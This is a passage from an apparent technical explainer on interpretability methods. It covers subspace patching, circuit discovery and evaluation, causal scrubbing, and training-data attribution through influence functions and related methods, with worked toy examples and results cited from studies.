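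A small set of neurons isn't necessarily easy to understand. Each of the 200 neurons may respond to several unrelated concepts, though this matters little on four sentence templates where those other concepts never come up. Neurons now look like the better unit to cite for a narrow, repeatable behaviour, since they require no extra training and leave no unexplained remainder of the MLP activations. The evidence is thinner for a single long and varied prompt, where labelled features are probably still easier to explain to a reader.

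### Models trained to have simpler parts

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method of analysis. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

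One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second neuron as its value, which copies the correct mark to the end. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the network in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

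Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Researchers have rarely used a circuit explanation to predict a failure that nobody had yet observed, but Gao and colleagues used this one to predict that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors in their model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

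The drawback is that this method explains a model built to be interpretable. Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the abilities of leading models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The team has also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, using learned maps to translate between their activations, but the results are preliminary. A sparse model trained this way would also be a replacement model, so there would be the same doubt about whether the original works in the same way.

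### When a patched direction creates its own effect

A subspace is a set of directions in activation space. Patching one direction, a unit vector $v$, replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_{\text{base}}+\big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction $v$ whose patch changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $y=2h_2+h_3=x$. The first value varies with $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal. For example, the base input could be 1 and the source input 5.

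1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source.
2. Choose the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the disconnected value with the unused one.
3. Along $v$ the two runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$, entirely because of the disconnected value.
4. The patch adds $4/\sqrt2$ times $v$, which is (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
5. The output is $2\times2+1=5$, exactly as if the input had been 5.

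Patching either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1. The patch succeeds because a difference in $h_1$ pushes $h_2$ to a value it never has on any input.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed, as a percentage. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

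| What they patched | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, "disconnected" means only "not read by the three name movers". The learned direction in the MLP block seems to carry the position of the names, but replacing the whole block's activation slightly helps the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, which couldn't have learned anything about names.

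Several of the researchers who developed DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about distributed representations. They show that removing the disconnected part also weakens the patch along $h_3$, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, and reduces its output from 5 to 1.8. By the same calculation, the misleading direction's output falls only to 2.6, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If the analyst rescales what remains to unit length, both directions give 5 again and the test doesn't distinguish them.

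Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patches in the MLP blocks changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with rates around 85% that they have seen in other work. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts about half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

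The reply weakens one diagnostic test but not the comparison with the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows why that comparison is useful by proving that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0) contributes +4, (1, −1, 0) contributes −4 and $h_3$ contributes +4, for a total of 4.

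Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that the training objective largely determines the size of the excess. The usual objective for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one small model, a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state there. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction in the table above overshoots, with 140.7% against 123.6%.

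An explanation that cites a subspace should therefore also report the effect of the whole activation. If the whole activation has no effect, the subspace shows what someone could make the model do, but it is a poor candidate for explaining why the model answered as it did. The whole activation could still have no effect because two real signals cancel inside the MLP block. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the general explanation, because almost every MLP block between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

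### Weights as causes

Weights are the only unit that training changes directly, so they connect an output to the signals that shaped it. An analyst can set a group of them to zero, but single entries of a matrix rarely correspond to single jobs. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac32\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1) the second piece outputs zero, and on (1, −1) the first one does. Each input therefore uses only one piece, although it uses all four entries of the original matrix. Parameter decomposition searches for pieces like these. In 2025 Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a version that splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and favours a split in which few pieces matter on any one input. Ablating a piece then tests whether that part of the weights was needed for a given output.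 However, a matrix can be split into simple pieces in infinitely many ways, so the pieces depend on the inputs used to find them, much as features depend on the autoencoder.

Comparing two checkpoints avoids having to invent a replacement value. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before a training stage and $\theta_1$ the weights after it, the analyst restores a group $G$ to its old values and measures the change in the behaviour $m$:

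$$E_G=m(\theta_1)-m(\theta_1\mid G\leftarrow\theta_0)$$

Citing the weights that training changed explains why the model does something now that it didn't do before. It leaves out everything the model had already learned, and it doesn't identify the examples or rewards that changed the weights. In the Matryoshka Attribution work, Arora and colleagues tied one trained behaviour to about 1% of the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model. That is still about 80 million weights, so the result narrows down where training had its effect but doesn't explain how the behaviour works. It also doesn't rule out that a different 1% would have worked as well.

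### A place to cite and a place to repair

Readers often take a location as advice on where to fix the model. Research on editing facts shows why that can fail. Causal tracing is denoising with a prompt corrupted by random noise. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, and then changed facts with an editing method called ROME. It adds a simple matrix to the second weight matrix of one MLP block:

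$$W'=W+a\,b^{\top}$$

The vector $b$ responds to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and $a$ pushes the output towards the new answer, such as Rome. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME also works in layers where tracing doesn't place the fact. This suggests that tracing doesn't show where to edit, because if it did, edits should work best in the layers it identifies and fail elsewhere.

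Makelov and colleagues propose a mechanism for this result. They approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction of the MLP activations, and scored each intervention by how far it moved the new answer's probability from its original value towards 1. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001. The edit seems to create a path through the MLP block much as the misleading patch does, and such a path should be available in most MLP blocks, whether or not they store the fact.

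A successful edit to a layer isn't evidence that the fact was stored there, and a high tracing score isn't evidence that the layer is the best one to edit. Restoring weights from an earlier checkpoint is a partial exception, because the experiment that locates the weights is also the repair. For other units, an engineer has to test the repair itself, including its effect on related facts, which edits often fail to update. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still name the Seine as the nearest river.

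## Selecting a circuit and testing it

Most explanations of a mechanism cite several units working together. A circuit is a set of network components, and the connections (edges) between them, thought to produce the behaviour. To report a circuit, an analyst has to cut a long ranking to a short list and then check that the listed parts reproduce the model's behaviour.

### From scores to a circuit

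The simplest rule is to keep the highest-scoring edges. This can fail because an edge carries information from the prompt to the output only as part of a chain. Suppose a network has two routes to the output, one through A and one through B.

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input → A | 2 |
| A → output | 5 |
| Input → B | 7 |
| B → output | 1 |

If the circuit is limited to two edges, picking the two with the highest scores gives Input → B and A → output. These don't connect, so nothing from the input reaches the output. A greedy method starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that feeds something already in the circuit. It adds A → output and then Input → A, which form a working route with a total score of 7. An exact optimiser compares whole routes and chooses the one through B, which scores 8.

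Disconnected circuits are a practical problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a prompt. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits built from integrated-gradient scores recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size found by ACDC, a pruning method, recovered 79% to 99%.

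Leaving out all edges with negative scores can push faithfulness above 1, as on the MIB leaderboard, but ranking edges by absolute score can include too many negative ones. Nikankin and colleagues reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. Together with an exact optimiser, this brought the circuits closer to the full model in four of six public tests, though the best share varied with the model and the task.

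ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't need a ranking. It starts with the whole network and goes through the edges one at a time, replacing the signal on each with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If $D(C)$ is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of circuit $C$, the method removes edge $e$ when

$$D(C\setminus\{e\})-D(C)<\tau$$

ACDC does not restore the edges it removes, so it tests each edge in a network that is already missing many others. In the toy network where either A or B is enough to produce the output, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the second edge still produces the output. It then has to keep the second edge. The order of testing therefore determines which of the two causes the explanation cites.

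The threshold $\tau$ determines the size of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values for each model and chose among those where no other value gave a circuit both smaller and closer to the model. For Pythia-1.4B they used about 0.0006, which kept 2.6% of the 80,581 edges. The next value up or down would have changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three, so a reported size of "about 2,000 edges" partly reflects the analyst's choice of threshold. Small losses also add up, and the final divergence was 0.50, nearly 800 times the loss allowed for any one edge.

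### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The usual normalised score is

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\emptyset}{m_M-m_\emptyset}$$

where $m_M$ is the target metric for the full model, $m_C$ the metric for the circuit and $m_\emptyset$ the metric with everything ablated. If the full model's logit difference is 4.0, the circuit's is 3.3 and the fully ablated network's is 0.5, then

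$$F=\frac{3.3-0.5}{4.0-0.5}=0.8$$

The circuit recovers 80% of the difference that the ablated parts make. Without the subtraction, an empty circuit would score 0.5/4.0, or 12.5%, instead of 0%.

Researchers usually average the metric over many prompts, so a circuit can score 1 even if its values are far too high on half of them and far too low on the rest. On a single prompt, the ratio can give a good circuit a score far from 1. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 0.6, the ablated network's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.9. The circuit then scores 4.0, although it is only 0.3 logits away from the model, closer than the circuit that scored 0.8, which was 0.7 away.

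Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the prompts with extremely bad scores in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M were usually those where the ratio's denominator was close to zero. On one prompt, a 31-edge circuit scored within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but a larger circuit missed it by about 80. For a single output, it is therefore better to report the three metric values than the ratio alone.

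Wang and colleagues, in their study of the Mary-and-John sentences, added two further criteria. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including backups. To test this, the analyst removes the same set $K$ of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the full model. In a complete circuit, the two damaged networks still behave alike for every choice of $K$:

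$$\left|m(C\setminus K)-m(M\setminus K)\right|\approx 0$$

A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous parts. For each component $c$ there must be some $K$ such that removing $c$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$\left|m(C\setminus(K\cup\{c\}))-m(C\setminus K)\right|\gg 0$$

The toy network in which either A or B is enough shows why all three criteria are useful.

| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
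|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: without A the circuit outputs 0, but the full network still outputs 1 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: A matters once B is gone |
| A, B and an idle component | Yes | Yes | No |

An analyst who checks only faithfulness and size will report A and miss the redundancy. Large circuits have too many sets $K$ to test them all, so researchers sample them or search for the most damaging ones. Papers also define the terms differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues use "minimality" for the fraction of edges that the circuit keeps, which measures its size but doesn't show whether every edge is needed.

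### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also includes claims about what the circuit's components do, and these can be wrong even when the circuit is faithful. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test such claims directly.

1. For each component in the circuit, state which property of the input its activation carries.
2. Replace the activation with one from a randomly chosen input that has the same property. If the claim is right, the swap should make no difference.
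3. Do the same for whatever feeds that component, working back from the output to the prompt.
4. Give the components outside the circuit activations from unrelated inputs, and compare the target metric with the full model's.

One claim might be that the previous-token head records only the identity of the preceding token. To scrub this claim in the "Marta Quill" letter, the analyst replaces the head's output at "Quill" with its output at a word that follows "Marta" in a different text. If the induction head also relied on the position of "Marta", the swap would lower the logit of "Quill", even if the two heads had scored perfectly on an ordinary faithfulness test.

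Passing a causal scrubbing test is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing is against it. Two omitted effects can cancel on average, and a vague hypothesis rarely fails. If the analyst claims that an attention head's activation depends on every word of the prompt, the only permitted replacement comes from an identical prompt, so the claim passes automatically. Passing therefore means little unless the explanation is much simpler than the network.

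### How the ablation affects the score

In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that the faithfulness of published circuits depends heavily on details of the ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The columns show normalised faithfulness for three ways of replacing the activations outside each circuit.

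| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand (26 heads) | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients (6,498 edges) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Learned mask (about 260 edges) | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Of the four circuits, the learned mask is furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resampling. An analyst could therefore present it as the worst or the best by choosing the ablation method.

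Researchers can test a circuit by ablating every edge outside it, or by ablating only the components that contribute no edge to it. The second test is looser, because a component that contributes one edge keeps all its other outgoing edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that using the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If an explanation presents a circuit as a set of edges, the circuit should pass the stricter test.

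### Scores that favour the worse circuit

Although faithfulness is imprecise, an analyst might still use it to choose between two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it picks the better one. They compared circuits of equal size, so neither benefited from keeping more of the network. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, as closeness to the model's output distribution in KL divergence, and then how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on 100 other prompts. For a task about comparing years, they counted any valid year as correct. A pair is misranked if the more faithful circuit agrees with the model less often on the second set.

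They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks with small pretrained models, and compared the circuits that each method produced. With activations from other prompts as replacements, these were the results:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss of agreement in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (gradients) | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
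| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP (learned mask) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs, so the score carries information. Most of the mistakes were also small. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point loss amounts to three answers out of 300. Some of the misrankings may therefore be sampling noise.

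In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made the competing circuits by swapping parts of a known one, and the losses with zero ablation were far larger. On the year-comparison task, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the pairs, and the circuit it favoured had on average 25.5 points less agreement than the other. Resampling misranked 4.4% of the same pairs.

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem partly to "context distortion". Components inside the circuit receive signals from outside it, and ablation replaces those signals, so the circuit runs under conditions that don't arise in the intact model. One circuit may be less affected by these conditions than another without being closer to the model's real mechanism.

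To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap in agreement of at least half a point. For each pair, they restored the normal values of some of the replaced signals and checked whether the other circuit now ranked as more faithful. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals per pair, then tested the successful ones on the held-out prompts. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough, typically the signals feeding a single component.

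Some reversals could be luck, since each pair got up to 50 tries. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals can also supply information that neither circuit would compute itself. The experiment is good evidence that context can determine which circuit scores higher, but the 96% does not estimate how often this happens in general.

It is also uncertain whether the circuit with higher agreement is better. Geng and colleagues measured agreement under resampling, which also distorts the context. Agreement and KL divergence also measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 40%. A circuit that gives them 99% and 1% chooses the same answer as the model but has a KL divergence of 1.18. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% chooses the wrong answer but has a divergence of only 0.02. The first circuit better explains why the model chose "Mary",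 while the second better explains why it was close to choosing "John".

Agreement has some support as a criterion. In ten small networks built to contain a known mechanism, the true circuits agreed with the model on 97% to 100% of answers, and agreement generally fell as more of the true circuit was swapped out. However, two circuits can agree with the model equally often and work differently, so agreement can't establish which one describes the mechanism. The most secure finding, which doesn't depend on agreement, is that changing only the replacement value can reverse the faithfulness ranking of the same two circuits.

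### Circuits that leave out the model's errors

People often ask for an explanation because a model got something wrong. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps heavily with Geng's, tested whether circuits reproduce such errors. They counted an error as reproduced only if the circuit gave the same wrong answer as the model.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 Mary-and-John sentences, so errors barely affect an average score. Under mean ablation, the four circuits in the table of faithfulness scores reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 and reproduced 15.2% of the errors. Three of the four circuits came from methods designed to match the model's whole output distribution, so the gap doesn't come from rewarding right answers during the search.

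One test used a small attention-only model to complete the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next argument. The model fails on about 35% of such prompts. Under mean ablation, a 500-edge circuit found with integrated gradients reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct choices, but its faithfulness was only 0.65. A hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 1.02 and reproduced 77.1% of the correct choices, but only 35.8% of the errors. Selecting by faithfulness would therefore have favored the circuit that fails to reproduce most of the errors.

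The rarity of errors explains only part of the gap. On a set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors.

The model also tends to prefer its wrong answers by only small margins, so any disturbance can change them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers preferred by equally small margins, several of the gaps on the science questions shrank, but the gap remained for every Mary-and-John circuit they tested.

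They then added attention heads to the hand-built circuit, each at a particular position in the sentence. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a new test set, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%, so the added heads do more than push the output in one direction.

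Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object with "snack" only in the input to those heads, the circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object word therefore helps to cause many of these mistakes, although the standard account of the task mentions only the names. If a company wants to know why its letter was addressed to "John", it should first check whether the proposed circuit also outputs "John" on that prompt.

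### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

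Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and a neuron's activations may fit a step in either account. Méloux and colleagues counted every consistent way to interpret the neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to swapped activations as each algorithm predicted, a test related to causal scrubbing. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Preferring simpler or sparser explanations didn't narrow the candidates to one.

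A network with six hidden neurons and essentially four inputs can easily have many explanations, because there are few observations to rule any out. Training the network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, and language models learn far more than four tasks. But enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Nobody can run a complete search on a language model, so it is unclear whether the number of tasks or the model's size would have the larger effect.

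Circuits in language models also vary with the prompts used to find them. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups that had almost no circuit edges in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. A circuit averaged over many templates could include parts that are irrelevant to the particular prompt whose output needs explaining.

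Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason not to infer that circuits with different edges use different mechanisms. Their copying task is similar to the induction example. The prompt contains five words, a target, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model must supply the target. They built prompts from four groups of words, ranging from rare to common, and a mixed control group. They ran ACDC three times per group on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

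Two runs on the same group of words could give quite different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, two such circuits shared on average 39% of the edges found in either, compared with 37% for circuits from different groups. Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges that appeared for only one group to the core that all groups shared. These edges improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared for most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The previous-token and induction heads were almost entirely in the shared core.

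Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the pruning method selects different circuits from a set of interchangeable ones that carry out the same mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did distinguish the two. However, the circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

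The two studies from June 2026 are compatible, since one changed the sentence template and the other changed only the words. Low overlap between the circuits for two templates is a reason to suspect different mechanisms, but confirming this requires running each circuit on the other template's prompts. Wu and colleagues used a circuit taken from another prompt in an intervention meant to encourage plural verbs, and it encouraged singular ones instead. This single case doesn't show how common such failures are.

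Comparing internal representations may also help. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share a mechanism without first describing it. They vary the parts of each model outside its circuit and check whether the representations differ more between the two models than within each one. Their method separated six hand-written algorithms for the same task. On the Mary-and-John sentences, it rated the Pythia models as similar to one another and mostly different from GPT-2, in line with earlier circuit studies. The method can't replace circuit discovery because it requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit.

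### What to claim when several circuits pass

The safest claim is that these components are sufficient to reproduce the answer on the tested prompts when everything else in the model is replaced in a specified way. Claiming that the model uses this circuit is stronger and requires evidence that the alternatives fail.

Repeating the search shows which components are stable. Those that appear in most of the circuits are good candidates to cite, and those that appear in only one are probably not worth mentioning. Requiring a component to appear in every circuit is too strict. In the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the edges common to all five sets of prompts recovered as little as 14% of a circuit's accuracy. In the either-enough network, the circuits {A} and {B} share no components, but each is sufficient. The explanation should then cite "A or B", and a completeness test can reveal the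 second option.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control the model can accept several explanations, as long as each one works. A writer who wants to describe the steps the model actually takes has to find an intervention, like the one on D in the backup network, for which the competing circuits imply different results, and then try it on the full model. If no available experiment separates the circuits, the explanation should describe what they share and name the steps where they differ.

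## Estimating the influence of training examples

A circuit describes how a finished model computes its answer, but it doesn't identify the documents that shaped the weights. To cite one of those documents as a cause, an analyst has to estimate what the model would have done if it had been trained without that document.

### Leaving one example out

The leave-one-out effect is the change in behaviour after removing one training example $z$ and retraining. The analyst compares the two models on the query $q$, which is the prompt together with the answer to be explained:

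$$\Delta_z=\ell(q,\theta_{-z})-\ell(q,\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights after training on all the data, and $\theta_{-z}$ the weights after training without $z$. A positive value means the model predicts the answer less well without $z$, so $z$ supported the answer. K and Søgaard (2021) use this sign convention in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) subtract in the opposite order in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, so a supporting example gets a negative score. Readers have to check the sign convention before interpreting any list of influential examples.

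The simplest case is a model that stores one number, the mean of its training data. If the data are 10, 10, 0 and 0, it predicts 5. Without one of the 10s it predicts 3.33, a change of −1.67. Without both 10s it predicts 0, a change of −5, which is three times the effect of removing one.

Exact leave-one-out effects for a corpus of a billion documents would take a billion training runs, so researchers estimate them.

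### The influence function

The influence function replaces retraining with a derivative.

1. Training minimises the average loss $\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i\ell(z_i,\theta)$. At the minimum $\theta^*$ the gradient of $\mathcal{J}$ is zero.
2. Subtract a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the loss on $z$, and call the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$. The gradient is zero there too:

$$\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

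3. Differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$. With $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{J}$, this gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

4. Each example has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so $\epsilon=1/N$ removes $z$ completely. Multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss gives the estimated change in that loss:

$$I(z,q)=\frac1N\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

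This has the same sign convention as $\Delta_z$. A formula for giving an example more weight, instead of removing it, has a minus sign in front.

In the four-number case, let the loss on a number $x$ be $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$. At $\theta=5$, the gradient for a 10 is −5 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change in the prediction from removing one 10 is −5/4, or −1.25. The true change is −1.67. The whole error comes from holding the Hessian fixed. Removing one of the four terms lowers the Hessian from 1 to 0.75, and dividing −1.25 by 0.75 gives −1.67. For removing both 10s, the estimate is −2.5, half the true change of −5.

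With 4,000 numbers, half of them 10 and half 0, the estimate for removing a single 10 would be off by only 0.025%. The estimate for removing all the 10s would still be half of the true value. Influence functions are therefore much more reliable for single examples than for a large share of the data.

### What the Hessian corrects for

Without the Hessian, the score would be a dot product of two gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (10, 0) and example B has (0, 1), so the dot products are 10 and 1. Suppose also that the curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Dividing each weight's term by its curvature gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 1 (leaving out the $1/N$). The steep curvature means that moving the first weight would greatly raise the loss on the rest of the data, so retraining without A would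 barely change that weight.

A model with eight billion weights has a Hessian with $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, which nobody can store or invert. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, approximates it by ignoring interactions between layers and splitting each layer's curvature into two small matrices. If a layer receives the input vector $a$ and the loss has gradient $s$ at the layer's output, the gradient for the layer's weights is $s\,a^{\top}$. K-FAC averages $aa^{\top}$ over the data to get $A$, averages $ss^{\top}$ to get $S$, and treats the two as statistically independent. Then

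$$H^{-1}\text{ applied to }s\,a^{\top}\;\approx\;S^{-1}\,(s\,a^{\top})\,A^{-1}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block of the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have two million. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along them. Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

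The Hessian of a neural network may also have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which makes the derivation fail. Researchers usually replace it with a related matrix whose curvature is never negative, and add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the two-weight example, $\lambda=1$ halves B's score and lowers A's by only 1%. K and Søgaard found that small changes in damping changed the scores a lot, so an explanation that cites influence scores should report the damping.

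### Other questions about the same example

Suppose a model knows a fact if at least one of two copies of a document is in its training data. Removing just one copy changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are 0. Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, applies Shapley averaging to training examples. In each order of adding the copies, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each copy averages 0.5 over the two orders.

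Several other methods replace the leave-one-out question with a different one.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Influence function | How would the trained weights shift if this example counted slightly less? |
| Data Shapley | How much does this example add, on average, to a smaller set of training data? |
| Datamodels and TRAK | Which score per example best predicts the outputs of models trained on random subsets? |
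| TracIn | How much did training steps on this example lower the query's loss at the time? |
| Unrolled differentiation and MAGIC | How would this training run have ended if this example had counted slightly less? |

Datamodels, introduced by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, are linear models that predict a network's output from which examples it was trained on. They are fitted to the outputs of many networks, each trained on a random subset of the training data. Each example's weight in the linear model is its influence score, which depends on the size of the subsets. For example, the training data might contain two copies of an example, either of which is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. If each copy has a 50% chance of being in a subset, each scores 0.5. If the chance is 90%, each scores only 0.1, because the other copy is usually there.

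TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues published in 2023, avoids training so many networks. It takes each example's gradient in a few trained networks, compresses the gradients with random projections, and calculates the scores as if each network were linear in its weights.

Swapping $q$ and $z$ leaves the influence formula's product unchanged, so an analyst can also train the model briefly on its output and see which training examples' losses change. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this with two copies of the model, making one better at producing the output and the other worse. Their score is the absolute difference between an example's losses under the two copies, so it doesn't distinguish examples that supported the output from examples that opposed it.

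### Credit along the training run

TracIn, introduced by Garima Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, follows the query's loss during training and credits each change to the example used in that step. Suppose the four-number model starts at 0, has a learning rate of 0.5, and takes one step on each of 10, 10, 0 and 0. Its predictions after each step are 5, 7.5, 3.75 and 1.875. For a query whose right answer is 10, the step on the first 10 lowers the loss by 37.5 and the step on the second lowers it by 9.4. But skipping either step would raise the final loss by 5.3. TracIn's credits correctly describe this run, but they aren't estimates of the effect of removing an example.

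Real training uses batches, so the practical version adds up dot products of gradients at saved checkpoints $\theta_i$, with learning rates $\eta_i$:

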